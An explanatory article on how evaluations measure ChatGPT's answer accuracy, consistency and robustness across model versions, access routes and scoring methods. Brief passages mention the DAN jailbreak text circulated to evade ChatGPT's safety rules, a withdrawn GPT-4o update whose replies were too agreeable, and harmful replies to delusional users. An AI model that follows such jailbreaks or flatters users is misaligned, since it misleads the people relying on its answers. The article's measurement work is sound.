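# How reliably ChatGPT answers questions: what evaluations found and how to weigh them

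## ChatGPT and the meaning of a reliable answer

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI launched it in November 2022. A user types a question, and the reply comes from a large language model, a statistical model that OpenAI has trained on a vast amount of text. *In ChatGPT We Trust?* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023. According to OpenAI, a billion people were using it every week by August 2026.

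ChatGPT's answers read fluently whether or not they are right, so a user who doesn't know the subject may not notice an error. Shen and colleagues describe a lawyer who used ChatGPT in May 2023 to find precedents for a brief against the airline Avianca. The cases did not exist, and the lawyer faced sanctions. Such an episode shows that errors happen, but not how often. To measure that, researchers put large fixed sets of questions to ChatGPT and mark the answers. Shen and colleagues used 5,695 questions in eight subject areas, from law and medicine to recreation. Their results and later ones are easy to misread, because "ChatGPT" has referred to many models and "reliable" can mean several things.

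### One name, many models

ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI has repeatedly changed the model inside it. The main changes are listed below. Most of the dates are in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *ChatGPT release notes*, and a history in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* fills some gaps.

| Date | Model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT opens to the public |
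| March 2023 | GPT-4 | A stronger model, at first with restricted access |
| By July 2024 | GPT-4o | The default model until August 2025 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | The first reasoning model |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Stronger reasoning models |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | New default, with automatic switching between quick replies and longer reasoning |
| November 2025 to July 2026 | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | Six versions in about eight months |
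| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, then Sol and Luna | A new generation in three sizes |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | The newest models |

The biggest change in this sequence came with o1-preview. Earlier models began their answers straight away. A reasoning model first writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and then gives its final answer. OpenAI described the new series as designed "to spend more time thinking before they respond". At first, subscribers had to pick such a model from a menu. GPT-5 made the choice automatic, and by August 2026 a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave Plus and Pro subscribers both instant and slower replies. A score from 2023 therefore describes a model that worked differently from the ones most people use now.

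The date of a conversation is not enough to identify the model, either. In October 2026 most paying users of the Chat tab, the part of ChatGPT for ordinary conversation, got GPT-6 Sol. People on the Free and Go plans got the smaller GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option ran on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November, first in ChatGPT Work, the programming tool Codex and the API, which developers and most researchers use to query a model directly (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The Chat tab got its own version of GPT-6.2 Sol about a week later (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*). OpenAI also set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and some users objected that the replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Such complaints are weak evidence about accuracy, since people also grow attached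 to a model's tone.

OpenAI can change a model without renaming it, as it did several times with GPT-4o. When it announced the update of 12 August 2024, the company admitted that it could not yet tell users exactly how the responses differed. In late April 2025 it withdrew another GPT-4o update within days because the responses had become too agreeable. OpenAI also changes a model's settings. In January 2026 it shortened the default reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster replies, and by mistake it also shortened the reasoning time of the option meant for harder questions. Until OpenAI corrected the mistake on 4 February, anyone who tested that option was testing a weaker configuration under the same name.

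### How the model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the reply.

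Asked "What is the capital of Australia?", the model might give Canberra a probability of 70%, Sydney 25% and Melbourne 5% (these figures are invented). Someone who asked a hundred times would get Canberra about seventy times and Sydney about twenty-five, because the model draws each answer at random from the same probabilities. An early draw also affects the rest of the answer. Once the model has written "Sydney", it computes all later probabilities from text that includes "Sydney", and it may well add a fluent sentence or two supporting the wrong city.

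A setting called temperature changes how strongly the draw favors the more likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, Canberra rises to about 88% and Sydney falls to 11%. At 2, Canberra falls to 54% and Sydney rises to 32%. The formula is undefined at 0, so by convention temperature 0 means that the software always takes the most likely token. This makes answers more repeatable but doesn't make them correct. If the model had given Sydney the 70%, temperature 0 would produce Sydney every time.

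Because ChatGPT's answers vary by chance, Shen and colleagues ran every test five times and reported the averages. They left the temperature at its default of 1, which was closer to what ordinary users experienced at the time. Other researchers prefer a temperature of 0 because they hope to get the same answer each time they ask a question, but answers can still vary when the model runs on a company's servers.

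In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traced one reason the same question can get different replies to the way servers batch requests. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. When Thinking Machines' engineers multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times, every result was identical to the last bit, which counted against the common explanation that a chip's parallel cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. When they changed how many rows the chip handled together, the results for the same row changed. A server groups many users' requests into batches whose size depends on how busy it is, so the same question can get very slightly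 different token probabilities at different times. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

Testers can no longer choose the temperature for the newest models, so the question of which setting is right has largely gone away. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. The restriction predates GPT-6. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message in which the API rejects a temperature of 0.1 and accepts only the default of 1. To measure how much such a model's answers vary, a tester has to ask the same question repeatedly and tally the answers.

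### Kinds of question

What counts as a correct answer depends on the form of the question. Shen and colleagues sorted their questions into four formats and gave an example of each. A yes/no question may come with a short text. In their example, ChatGPT receives a passage about the Long Island Iced Tea and has to determine whether the drink contains tea. The correct answer is no. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks from a list. For example, it has to choose whether having fun, receiving respect, trying their best or winning is most important for runners in a race. The answer key gives "trying their best".

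An extractive question asks for a phrase from an accompanying text. For instance, given a passage on the American football player Cam Newton and asked who plays quarterback for the Panthers, the model should return his name. Some test sets include questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model recognises this. In the sample that Shen and colleagues drew from one such set, SQuAD2, 356 of 698 questions had no answer in the text. The remaining format, which researchers call abstractive, has the model reply in its own words, in anything from a single sentence to several paragraphs. This format is the closest to how people use ChatGPT and the hardest to mark, since a correct reply can take many forms.

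These formats differ in how many questions a model can get right by guessing. On average, random guessing gets half of yes/no questions right, a quarter of questions with four options, and almost none that require a free answer. A score of 60% is therefore modest on yes/no questions but could be strong on free-answer questions.

In either format, some questions come with a text that contains the answer, while others require the model to rely on what its training has stored in its parameters. Researchers call the second kind closed-book questions. They make up three of the four multiple-choice sets and one of the three free-answer sets in Shen and colleagues' collection. A wrong answer to a question with a text means that the model misread the text, while a wrong closed-book answer means that what it has stored is incomplete or incorrect. In early 2023, most of what ChatGPT told its users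 was closed-book. OpenAI has since added web search and other tools, so a current model may look up a fact that GPT-3.5 had to supply from memory. A closed-book test of a current model fairly measures what it has stored, but may underrate the product that people use, which can search.

### What "reliable" can mean

Shen and colleagues count ChatGPT as reliable to the extent that it answers correctly and recognises questions that have no answer. OpenAI used the word differently when it released the model o3-pro in June 2025. It reported a "4/4 reliability" test, in which a model passes a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts. A model could do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

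Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Consistency is how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question again in the same words. Robustness is its ability to keep giving a correct answer when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Abstention is declining to answer or admitting to not knowing. It is useful only in the right places, since a model that declined every question would never be wrong but would be useless.

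A 2023 health test shows how far these properties can diverge. Koopman and Zuccon asked ChatGPT about 100 health topics, and *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. Accuracy was 80% when the only options were "yes" and "no", but fell to 33% when the researchers added "unsure". It was below 60% when they rephrased the prompts without changing the meaning, which is a failure of robustness. The drop to 33% is harder to interpret. If a topic has a known answer, "unsure" counts as a miss, so part of the drop may reflect caution rather than false statements. But if ChatGPT abandoned that many answers once "unsure" was available, those answers may not have been reliable in the first place. Accuracy figures alone cannot separate these explanations. The test also used the ChatGPT of 2023, so its numbers should not be applied to any current model.

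A system's consistency can differ from its accuracy just as easily. The following table uses invented data for three systems that each answer the same four questions four times, with the questions worded identically each time. Wrong answers are in italics.

| Question (correct answer) | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? (Canberra) | *Sydney, Sydney, Sydney, Sydney* | Canberra, *Sydney*, Canberra, Canberra | "I don't know", four times |
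| Largest planet in the solar system? (Jupiter) | Jupiter, four times | Jupiter, Jupiter, *Saturn*, Jupiter | Jupiter, four times |
| Year the Berlin Wall fell? (1989) | 1989, four times | *1991*, 1989, 1989, 1989 | 1989, four times |
| Metal with the symbol W? (tungsten) | tungsten, four times | tungsten, tungsten, tungsten, *titanium* | tungsten, four times |

Each system gives 12 correct answers out of 16 (75%). Running the test once would not reveal any difference, because each system gets three of the four questions right in every round. System A is perfectly consistent and always wrong about Australia. System B gets each question right in three of the four rounds, so it would score zero under OpenAI's four-out-of-four rule, while A and C would each score 75%. System C also fails to answer the Australia question correctly, but it never states anything false.

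A user could correct all of B's mistakes by asking each question several times and taking the most frequent answer. With A, repetition makes a wrong answer more convincing, because four identical replies look like confirmation.

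## Which version of ChatGPT was tested

Before testing ChatGPT, an evaluator has to choose a snapshot of the model, a reasoning setting, the instructions that precede each question, the tools the model may use, and whether to access it through the API or the chat interface. Any of these choices can change the score by several points, and sometimes by far more, even if the questions and marking stay the same.

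### Snapshot, reasoning and tools

A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. Shen and colleagues sent their questions to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, two snapshots from March 2023, so that other researchers could repeat the test. Some other API names, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, carry no date, and OpenAI can change the model behind them. The chat interface offers no snapshots. In *Authors’ Reply*, researchers who had tested ChatGPT on orthopedics questions through the website conceded that it may receive updates and lacks version control. They had used it because it is easy to reach. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* also relied on the website, to match typical use. Matching typical use is a good reason to test the website, but nobody can repeat such a test on the same system later.

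The reasoning setting can matter as much as the choice of model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 through the API with and without reasoning. Across nine sets of questions, it averaged 89.7% with reasoning and 84.7% without. On expert-level factual questions, it scored 58.0% with reasoning and 49.9% without.

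A tester using the chat interface may not know which setting produced an answer. *Accuracy of large language models in the Turkish dental specialization examination (DUS)* reports that GPT-5 in Auto mode got 83.3% of 1,027 questions right and GPT-4o got 82.1%, a difference that chance could explain. Auto mode mixes quick and reasoned replies in unknown proportions, so GPT-5 might have done better if it had used reasoning for every question.

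Tools affect which sources ChatGPT uses. Researchers in Hamburg collected more than 24,000 AI answers to questions about the news, and The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's sources differed depending on how it was accessed. API answers drew more on encyclopedias and niche sites and less on journalism, unless the question asked for a varied mix. Search also makes answers less repeatable. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) measured the word overlap between repeated answers to the same question on a scale from 0 to 1. With search on, it fell to 0.35 in both the API and the chat interface.

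### Instructions that precede the question

The API lets a developer put a system message before the user's question, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The chat interface adds a hidden message, and users can save standing instructions about themselves and the replies they want. *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026) describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT, each on their own account, whether a developer can make a model reason more when using the API. ChatGPT told one that this was impossible and told the other that it was possible, naming the part of the API to use. The wording of the question, the saved instructions, earlier conversations or chance could have caused the difference, and a single exchange isn't enough to tell which one did.

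Shen and colleagues tested system messages more systematically, on the GPT-3.5 snapshot. They left the message blank in their main test, then repeated the questions with eight roles. Telling the model it was an expert raised its accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, from 79.4% to 83.3%. Telling it to give convincing but wrong answers cut its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, from 76.6% to 37.1%.

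Other effects were harder to foresee. Telling the model to act as a "bad assistant" did not lower its scores on most question sets, and on OpenbookQA it did slightly better than with no role. Users circulated a text called DAN, short for "do anything now", to get around ChatGPT's safety rules. The text has nothing to do with accuracy, yet it lowered the score on the reading test RACE from 84.6% to 65.1%. With DAN, GPT-3.5 also identified 9.1% of the questions that had no answer, compared with 26.6% when the message was blank.

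The gains from helpful roles are less certain than these losses. On OpenbookQA, the five runs without a role had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the 1.7 points that "helpful assistant" added could be noise. The main results also used a blank message, so they describe only GPT-3.5 without instructions, whereas people who used the website got the model with OpenAI's hidden instructions.

### The same questions through the API and the chat interface

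Most researchers use the API because they can send thousands of questions automatically. Wang and colleagues at Stanford University checked whether the resulting scores hold for the chat interface. From March to May 2026, they put the same questions to seven chatbots and to the matching API models. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking), three of Anthropic's Claude and two of Google's Gemini. The researchers took the questions from nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and asked each one five times in the chat interface and five times through the API.

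The researchers tried to remove every difference except the point of access. They used new accounts with the same subscription and settings, sent all requests from one network, and turned off memory and other personalization. For ChatGPT they also disabled all tools. Their software waited until the API and every browser window were ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds, so an update was unlikely to affect only some of them. They reduced all replies to plain text and marked them by the same procedure. When a researcher checked 1,280 of the marked answers by hand, 98.7% of the readings agreed.

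The researchers describe one control inconsistently. They write in the method description that every question started in a new chat, but in the robustness checks they write that 200 of the questions ran in one session with earlier questions still in view. This seems to make no difference for ChatGPT. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 93.9% on those questions in the main test and 93.7% when they were rerun with a new chat for each.

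On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher in accuracy (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Its test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was also 2.1 points higher (96.9% against 94.8%). Of the 63 pairings of seven systems with nine benchmarks, 42 had an accuracy difference larger than chance would readily explain. The API was ahead in 40 of those, and the other two both involved GPT-5.3 Instant. The ChatGPT results, in percent, were as follows.

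| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.3 Instant, API | GPT-5.3 Instant, chat | GPT-5.4 Thinking, API | GPT-5.4 Thinking, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 98.3 | 93.3 | 99.0 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 88.3 | 91.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.4 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 91.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 89.0 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 84.8 |
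| WinoGrande | Choosing which of two options fits a blank | 94.4 | 87.1 | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 91.5 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert-level facts | 50.4 | 48.7 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| AITA | Not siding with both parties to a dispute | 67.6 | 70.6 | 84.8 | 75.6 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on WinoGrande in chat than through the API, a far larger gap than on any other benchmark. WinoGrande raises its average gap from 3.3 points to 5.0. Its chat answers on WinoGrande were also unstable, with a test-retest agreement of 77.5%, against 95.9% through the API. Shorter reasoning in chat would not easily explain the drop to 75.0% by itself, because GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% through the API with no reasoning.

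Which model does better can also depend on whether the test uses the API or the chat interface. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the chat interface. Across all seven systems, the two rankings agreed only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Wang and colleagues also write that moving from the API to the chat interface can reduce performance as much as going back a full model version. They base this on a comparison of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 without reasoning, whose scores differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark. But the newer model did worse on eight of the nine benchmarks, so the average measures how far the two versions differ in either direction, rather than what a user would lose by returning to the older one.

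### Attempts to reproduce the chat interface

Testers could use the more convenient API and still measure the public product if API settings could imitate the chat interface. Wang and colleagues first tried system messages. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's full hidden instructions, so they used versions that other people had extracted and circulated. These made API answers about as variable as chat answers. Average test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat interface's 94.8%.

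The borrowed instructions did not consistently bring accuracy closer to the chat scores. On HellaSwag, they lowered GPT-5.3 Instant's score from 88.3% to 63.0%, further from its chat score of 91.3%. On WinoGrande, they lowered GPT-5.4 Thinking's score by only 1.4 points, leaving most of the 19-point gap. On AITA, however, they lowered the same model's score from 84.8% to 73.4%, close to its chat score of 75.6%. Wang and colleagues report that the average gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Averaging the differences they list for each benchmark gives smaller figures, 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, but the gap did not close by either calculation.

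They then varied the temperature and a related setting, top-p, which restricts the random draw to the most likely tokens. In all four models they tried, neither setting changed accuracy by more than chance would explain. Changing the amount of reasoning had a detectable effect only for GPT-5.4 on HellaSwag, where accuracy rose from 92.1% at the low setting to 94.4% at the high one.

These trials covered only HellaSwag and BBQ, on which GPT-5.4 Thinking had gaps of 0.6 and 2.0 points. On WinoGrande, where the gap was large, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning but did not compare the low, medium and high settings. The results therefore rule out temperature as a general explanation more convincingly than they rule out reasoning.

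OpenAI does not disclose exactly which model answers in the chat interface, so Wang and colleagues matched each chat product to the API model with the closest documented name. If the two were different models, the interface did not cause all of the gap between their scores. All their ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan, and other plans may behave differently. The questions were standard test items, and many came with worked examples that an ordinary user would never type. The safest conclusion is that the API scores did not predict the chat scores to within a few points, for reasons outsiders cannot determine.

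### Gaps that run the other way

Other comparisons from 2026 confirm that the API and the chat interface differ, but the API does not always perform better. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and research assistants graded every ChatGPT reply for helpful and harmful behavior. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API, where harmful behavior was nearly twice as intense as in the chat interface. The chat version also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat version did worse.

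According to OpenAI's documentation, the API model names used in that study exist for testing the behavior of the chat models, but the models tested did not reproduce that behavior. Part of the gap may be because Kirgis and colleagues reached the API through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, stopped using OpenRouter after its results differed from those of the providers' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

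Scarso and colleagues asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups, for which a low rating is the better answer. In November 2025, GPT-4.1's average rating was 34.7 out of 100 through the API and a better 12.6 on the website. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 showed almost no difference (20.0 and 20.6). Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse on the website, averaging 35.7 against 15.0 through the API. The test used only one claim, and the API ran at temperature 0 while the websites used their normal settings. However, a fixed bias in one direction would not produce these mixed results.

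Refusals also depended on whether the model was reached through its website or the API. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 runs on its website but rated it 25 in every API run. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs and gave a number in the rest. Two testers who each used only one route could have disagreed about whether a model refuses such requests.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* compared the meaning of answers to BBQ questions, again on a scale where 1 is the closest match. The average similarity between answers to the same question was 0.80 for two API answers, 0.86 for two chat answers, and 0.63 for an API answer and a chat answer. Some of that difference comes from length, because API replies sometimes gave only the chosen option, while chat replies almost always added an explanation.

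The newest comparison, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), gave psychological questionnaires to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, through both the API and the public product. The API answers scored lower on hostility and aggression, although one might expect the public product to have stricter safety rules. These questionnaires do not measure accuracy, but the results suggest that the API and the product still differ in models newer than GPT-5.

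### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Models change over time, even for a tester who always uses the API. The best-known study of such change, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first version, from July 2023, the prompts asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply also shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June snapshot skipped the steps and wrote little more than "No".

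The figures spread quickly, but not always accurately. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 500 questions correctly, and the paper used the question of whether 17077 is prime as its example. Fortune (2023) instead reported that GPT-4 had correctly identified 17077 as prime 97.6% of the times it was asked, which would measure how consistently it answered a single question.

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the score measured only how often a model answered yes. A program that always answered yes would have scored 100% without checking a single number. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ran the same models on 500 composite numbers, which have factors other than 1 and themselves. The March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June GPT-4 called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5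 had switched the other way.

Narayanan and Kapoor also read the models' working. Asked about 19997, the March GPT-4 correctly listed the primes up to 139 as the possible factors to check. It then said that none of them divides 19997, without doing any of the divisions. They concluded that the models were guessing in both months and that OpenAI's updates had changed the default guess. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mostly from its expensive initial training, from its behavior, which companies adjust often and cheaply afterwards. They thought the test showed a change in behavior but gave no evidence of lost capability.

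Chen and colleagues revised the test to include composite numbers as well as primes. In the final version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (announced in Price, 2024), GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84% to 51% in the June snapshot. That is about what always giving the same answer would score on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

The revised figures also complicate the reply. If the results on the 500 primes were unchanged, 84% overall means that the March GPT-4 got about 70% of the composites right, so it did not call every number prime. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, which left only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. The March GPT-4 could apparently identify many easy composites but failed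 on the hard ones. By June it no longer identified even the easy ones under this prompt, though a different prompt might have restored the ability.

A similar problem affected the programming part of the study. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode and counted the programs that ran and passed without any editing. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June snapshot had begun putting formatting marks around its code, which the site's checker could not process. With the marks removed, the June programs solved 35 of the 50 problems, against 26 in March, according to a recount quoted in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code, which was still a real failure for a company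 that fed the output straight into other software.

Changes on the remaining tasks were smaller or more ambiguous. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, a drop OpenAI may have intended. Both models improved by about two points on visual puzzles. Many users at the time suspected OpenAI of deliberately weakening GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Zaharia confirmed that the paper did not make that accusation.

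### What a study has to record

A reader can interpret a ChatGPT score only if the study gives enough detail to identify the system that produced it:

- The full model name, with its date if it has one. For the chat interface, the study should give the name shown in the menu and the subscription plan.
- The reasoning setting, or a statement that ChatGPT chose it automatically. Even careful studies can leave this unclear. In the list that matches chat products to API models, Wang and colleagues give a reasoning level for Gemini but none for GPT-5.4.
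- The exact system message, or a statement that it was blank, together with any saved instructions, memory or earlier conversation.
- The tools that were available, above all web search.
- The point of access, including any intermediary such as OpenRouter. "ChatGPT" alone is too vague even for the public product. *Large Language Models for Traumatic Dental Injuries Across Web‐Based and Mobile‐Based Interfaces* reports that GPT-4o's open-ended answers earned higher quality scores on the website than in the mobile app.
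- The dates of the first and last question. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the same API name gave opposite behavior two months apart.
- The number of runs, the complete prompts and the rules for marking.

Papers should also include the models' raw answers. Because Chen and colleagues published their questions and the models' replies, Narayanan and Kapoor could find that every number tested was prime, and a forum user could recount the programs.

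## Scoring factual answers

Scoring answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions is largely mechanical. Shen and colleagues told ChatGPT which format to use, and software extracted the chosen option and compared it with the answer key. When a reply didn't follow the format, two people interpreted it independently and then agreed on which option it gave.

Marking only the chosen option can miss errors in the explanation. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* reports that all three chatbots did well on German medical questions but occasionally gave convincing but wrong explanations. The answer key can also be doubtful. One question described a patient with morning stiffness and enlarged end joints of the fingers, without redness or swelling. ChatGPT and DeepSeek both diagnosed arthrosis (joint wear), which was not among the options, while the key gave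 rheumatoid arthritis. Enlarged end joints are a typical sign of arthrosis, so the question may be at fault.

Testers score a free-text reply by comparing its words with a reference answer, asking people to grade it, or using a second language model to grade it.

### Exact match and word overlap

Under the strictest rule, exact match, a reply is correct only if it is identical to a reference answer. Software usually removes punctuation and capitalization before comparing them. *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Question Answering System* (Bahak, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to GPT-3.5 on SQuAD 1.1, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each prompt included the paragraph and an instruction to give only the answer, not a full sentence. Even so, only 44.4% of the replies matched exactly.

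Word overlap gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the same test, GPT-3.5 averaged 87% recall, 62% precision and an F1 of 67%. Its replies usually contained the reference words, but often with extra words that prevented an exact match. The true share of correct answers is probably between 44% and 87%, a range too wide to be very useful.

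The table below shows how these measures score five replies to the question "Which team represented the NFC at Super Bowl 50?" The reference answer is "Carolina Panthers". Bahak and colleagues got the last reply from GPT-3.5, and the others are invented.

| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carolina Panthers | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The Carolina Panthers represented the NFC | Yes | No | 33% | 100% | 50% |
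| The Panthers | Yes | No | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Carolina Hurricanes | No | No | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Denver Broncos | No | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Exact match rejects two correct replies. F1 gives those two the same score as the Carolina Hurricanes, an ice hockey team.

Bahak and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 answers questions less well than specialised models such as LUKE, which reached 90.2% exact match. But part of LUKE's lead comes from how it words its answers, because its developers trained it to copy a phrase from the paragraph it is given, and the reference answers take the same form.

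For answers of a sentence or more, Shen and colleagues used ROUGE-L. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and a reference answer, even with other words in between, and converts its length into a score from 0 to 1. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for a paragraph of explanation, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.21 when the question was in the present tense and 0.18 when it was in the past. These scores measure overlap in wording, not the share of explanations that were right. Two good explanations of the same thing can share few words, so a low ROUGE-L score is weak evidence of error.

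### Matching answers to 190,000 questions

In *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?*, Tan, Min and colleagues (2023) needed a way to automatically score full-sentence answers to about 190,000 questions. Earlier researchers had mostly marked such answers by hand, and so had tested few of them, with 200 questions in one study and 30 in another. Tan and colleagues tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the snapshot that Shen and colleagues also used), GPT-4, three older OpenAI models and FLAN-T5, an openly available model from outside the GPT family.

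The questions came from eight datasets built on knowledge bases, which are databases that store facts as links between people, places and other things. Wikidata is a public example. Many questions required combining several facts, and the models had to answer from memory.

The matching worked in three steps. In an invented example, the question is who wrote a certain novel, the reference answer is "Mark Twain", and the model's answer is "The novel was written by Samuel Clemens."

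1. A parser analyses the grammar of the reply and extracts its noun and verb phrases as candidate answers. Here they would include "the novel" and "Samuel Clemens".
2. The software adds to the reference answer all the other names that Wikidata lists for it, in several languages. Mark Twain's would include his real name, Samuel Clemens.
3. A language model called m-BERT turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that places phrases with similar uses close together. The software compares every candidate with every accepted name by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If the highest similarity reaches 0.78, the reply counts as correct.

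For numbers, dates and yes/no answers, Tan and colleagues accepted only an exact match. They do not explain this exception, but the vectors for 1989 and 1991 may well be similar, so comparing vectors could mark a wrong year as correct.

The researchers chose the similarity threshold of 0.78 by experiment. A threshold that is too low accepts wrong answers, and one that is too high rejects correct answers in unusual wording. They sampled 3,000 questions of the types that allow approximate matching and marked all six models' answers by hand. They then tried thresholds from 0.38, the lowest similarity between a reference answer and one of its own aliases, up to 1. At 1, which accepts only exact matches, the automatic marking rejected correct answers in 3.89% of cases on average. At 0.78, the two kinds of error together came to 2.71%, the lowest total.

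Approximate matching removed about 30% of the marking errors. Extracting phrases and adding aliases probably helped more, since the error rate was already under 4% before approximate matching. Bahak and colleagues compared whole replies with the reference answer, so a few extra words were enough for a correct reply to be marked wrong.

The method can still accept wrong answers because it requires only one matching phrase. If the correct answer is Mark Twain, the reply "It was Charles Dickens, not Mark Twain" could pass. The 2.71% error rate should include such errors if they occurred in the sample. However, Tan and colleagues appear to have used the same sample to choose the threshold and to measure its error, which makes the figure slightly optimistic. The figure also does not cover numbers and dates.

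### ChatGPT against specialised systems

For each dataset, Tan and colleagues compared the models' scores with the best published score from a system built for this kind of question. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Measure | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQApro | Accuracy | 47.93 | 57.20 | 94.20 |
| LC-quad2.0 | F1 | 42.76 | 54.95 | 33.10 |
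| WQSP | Accuracy | 83.70 | 90.45 | 73.10 |
| CWQ | Accuracy | 64.02 | 71.00 | 72.20 |
| GrailQA | Accuracy | 46.77 | 51.40 | 76.31 |
| GraphQ | F1 | 53.10 | 63.20 | 31.80 |
| QALD-9 | F1 | 45.71 | 57.20 | 67.82 |
| MKQA | Accuracy | 44.30 | 59.20 | 46.00 |

ChatGPT beat the specialised system on LC-quad2.0, WQSP and GraphQ. GPT-4 also beat it on MKQA, and scored 5 to 15 points higher than ChatGPT on every dataset. Tan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models had overtaken specialised systems on some older datasets but still lagged on newer ones such as KQApro and GrailQA.

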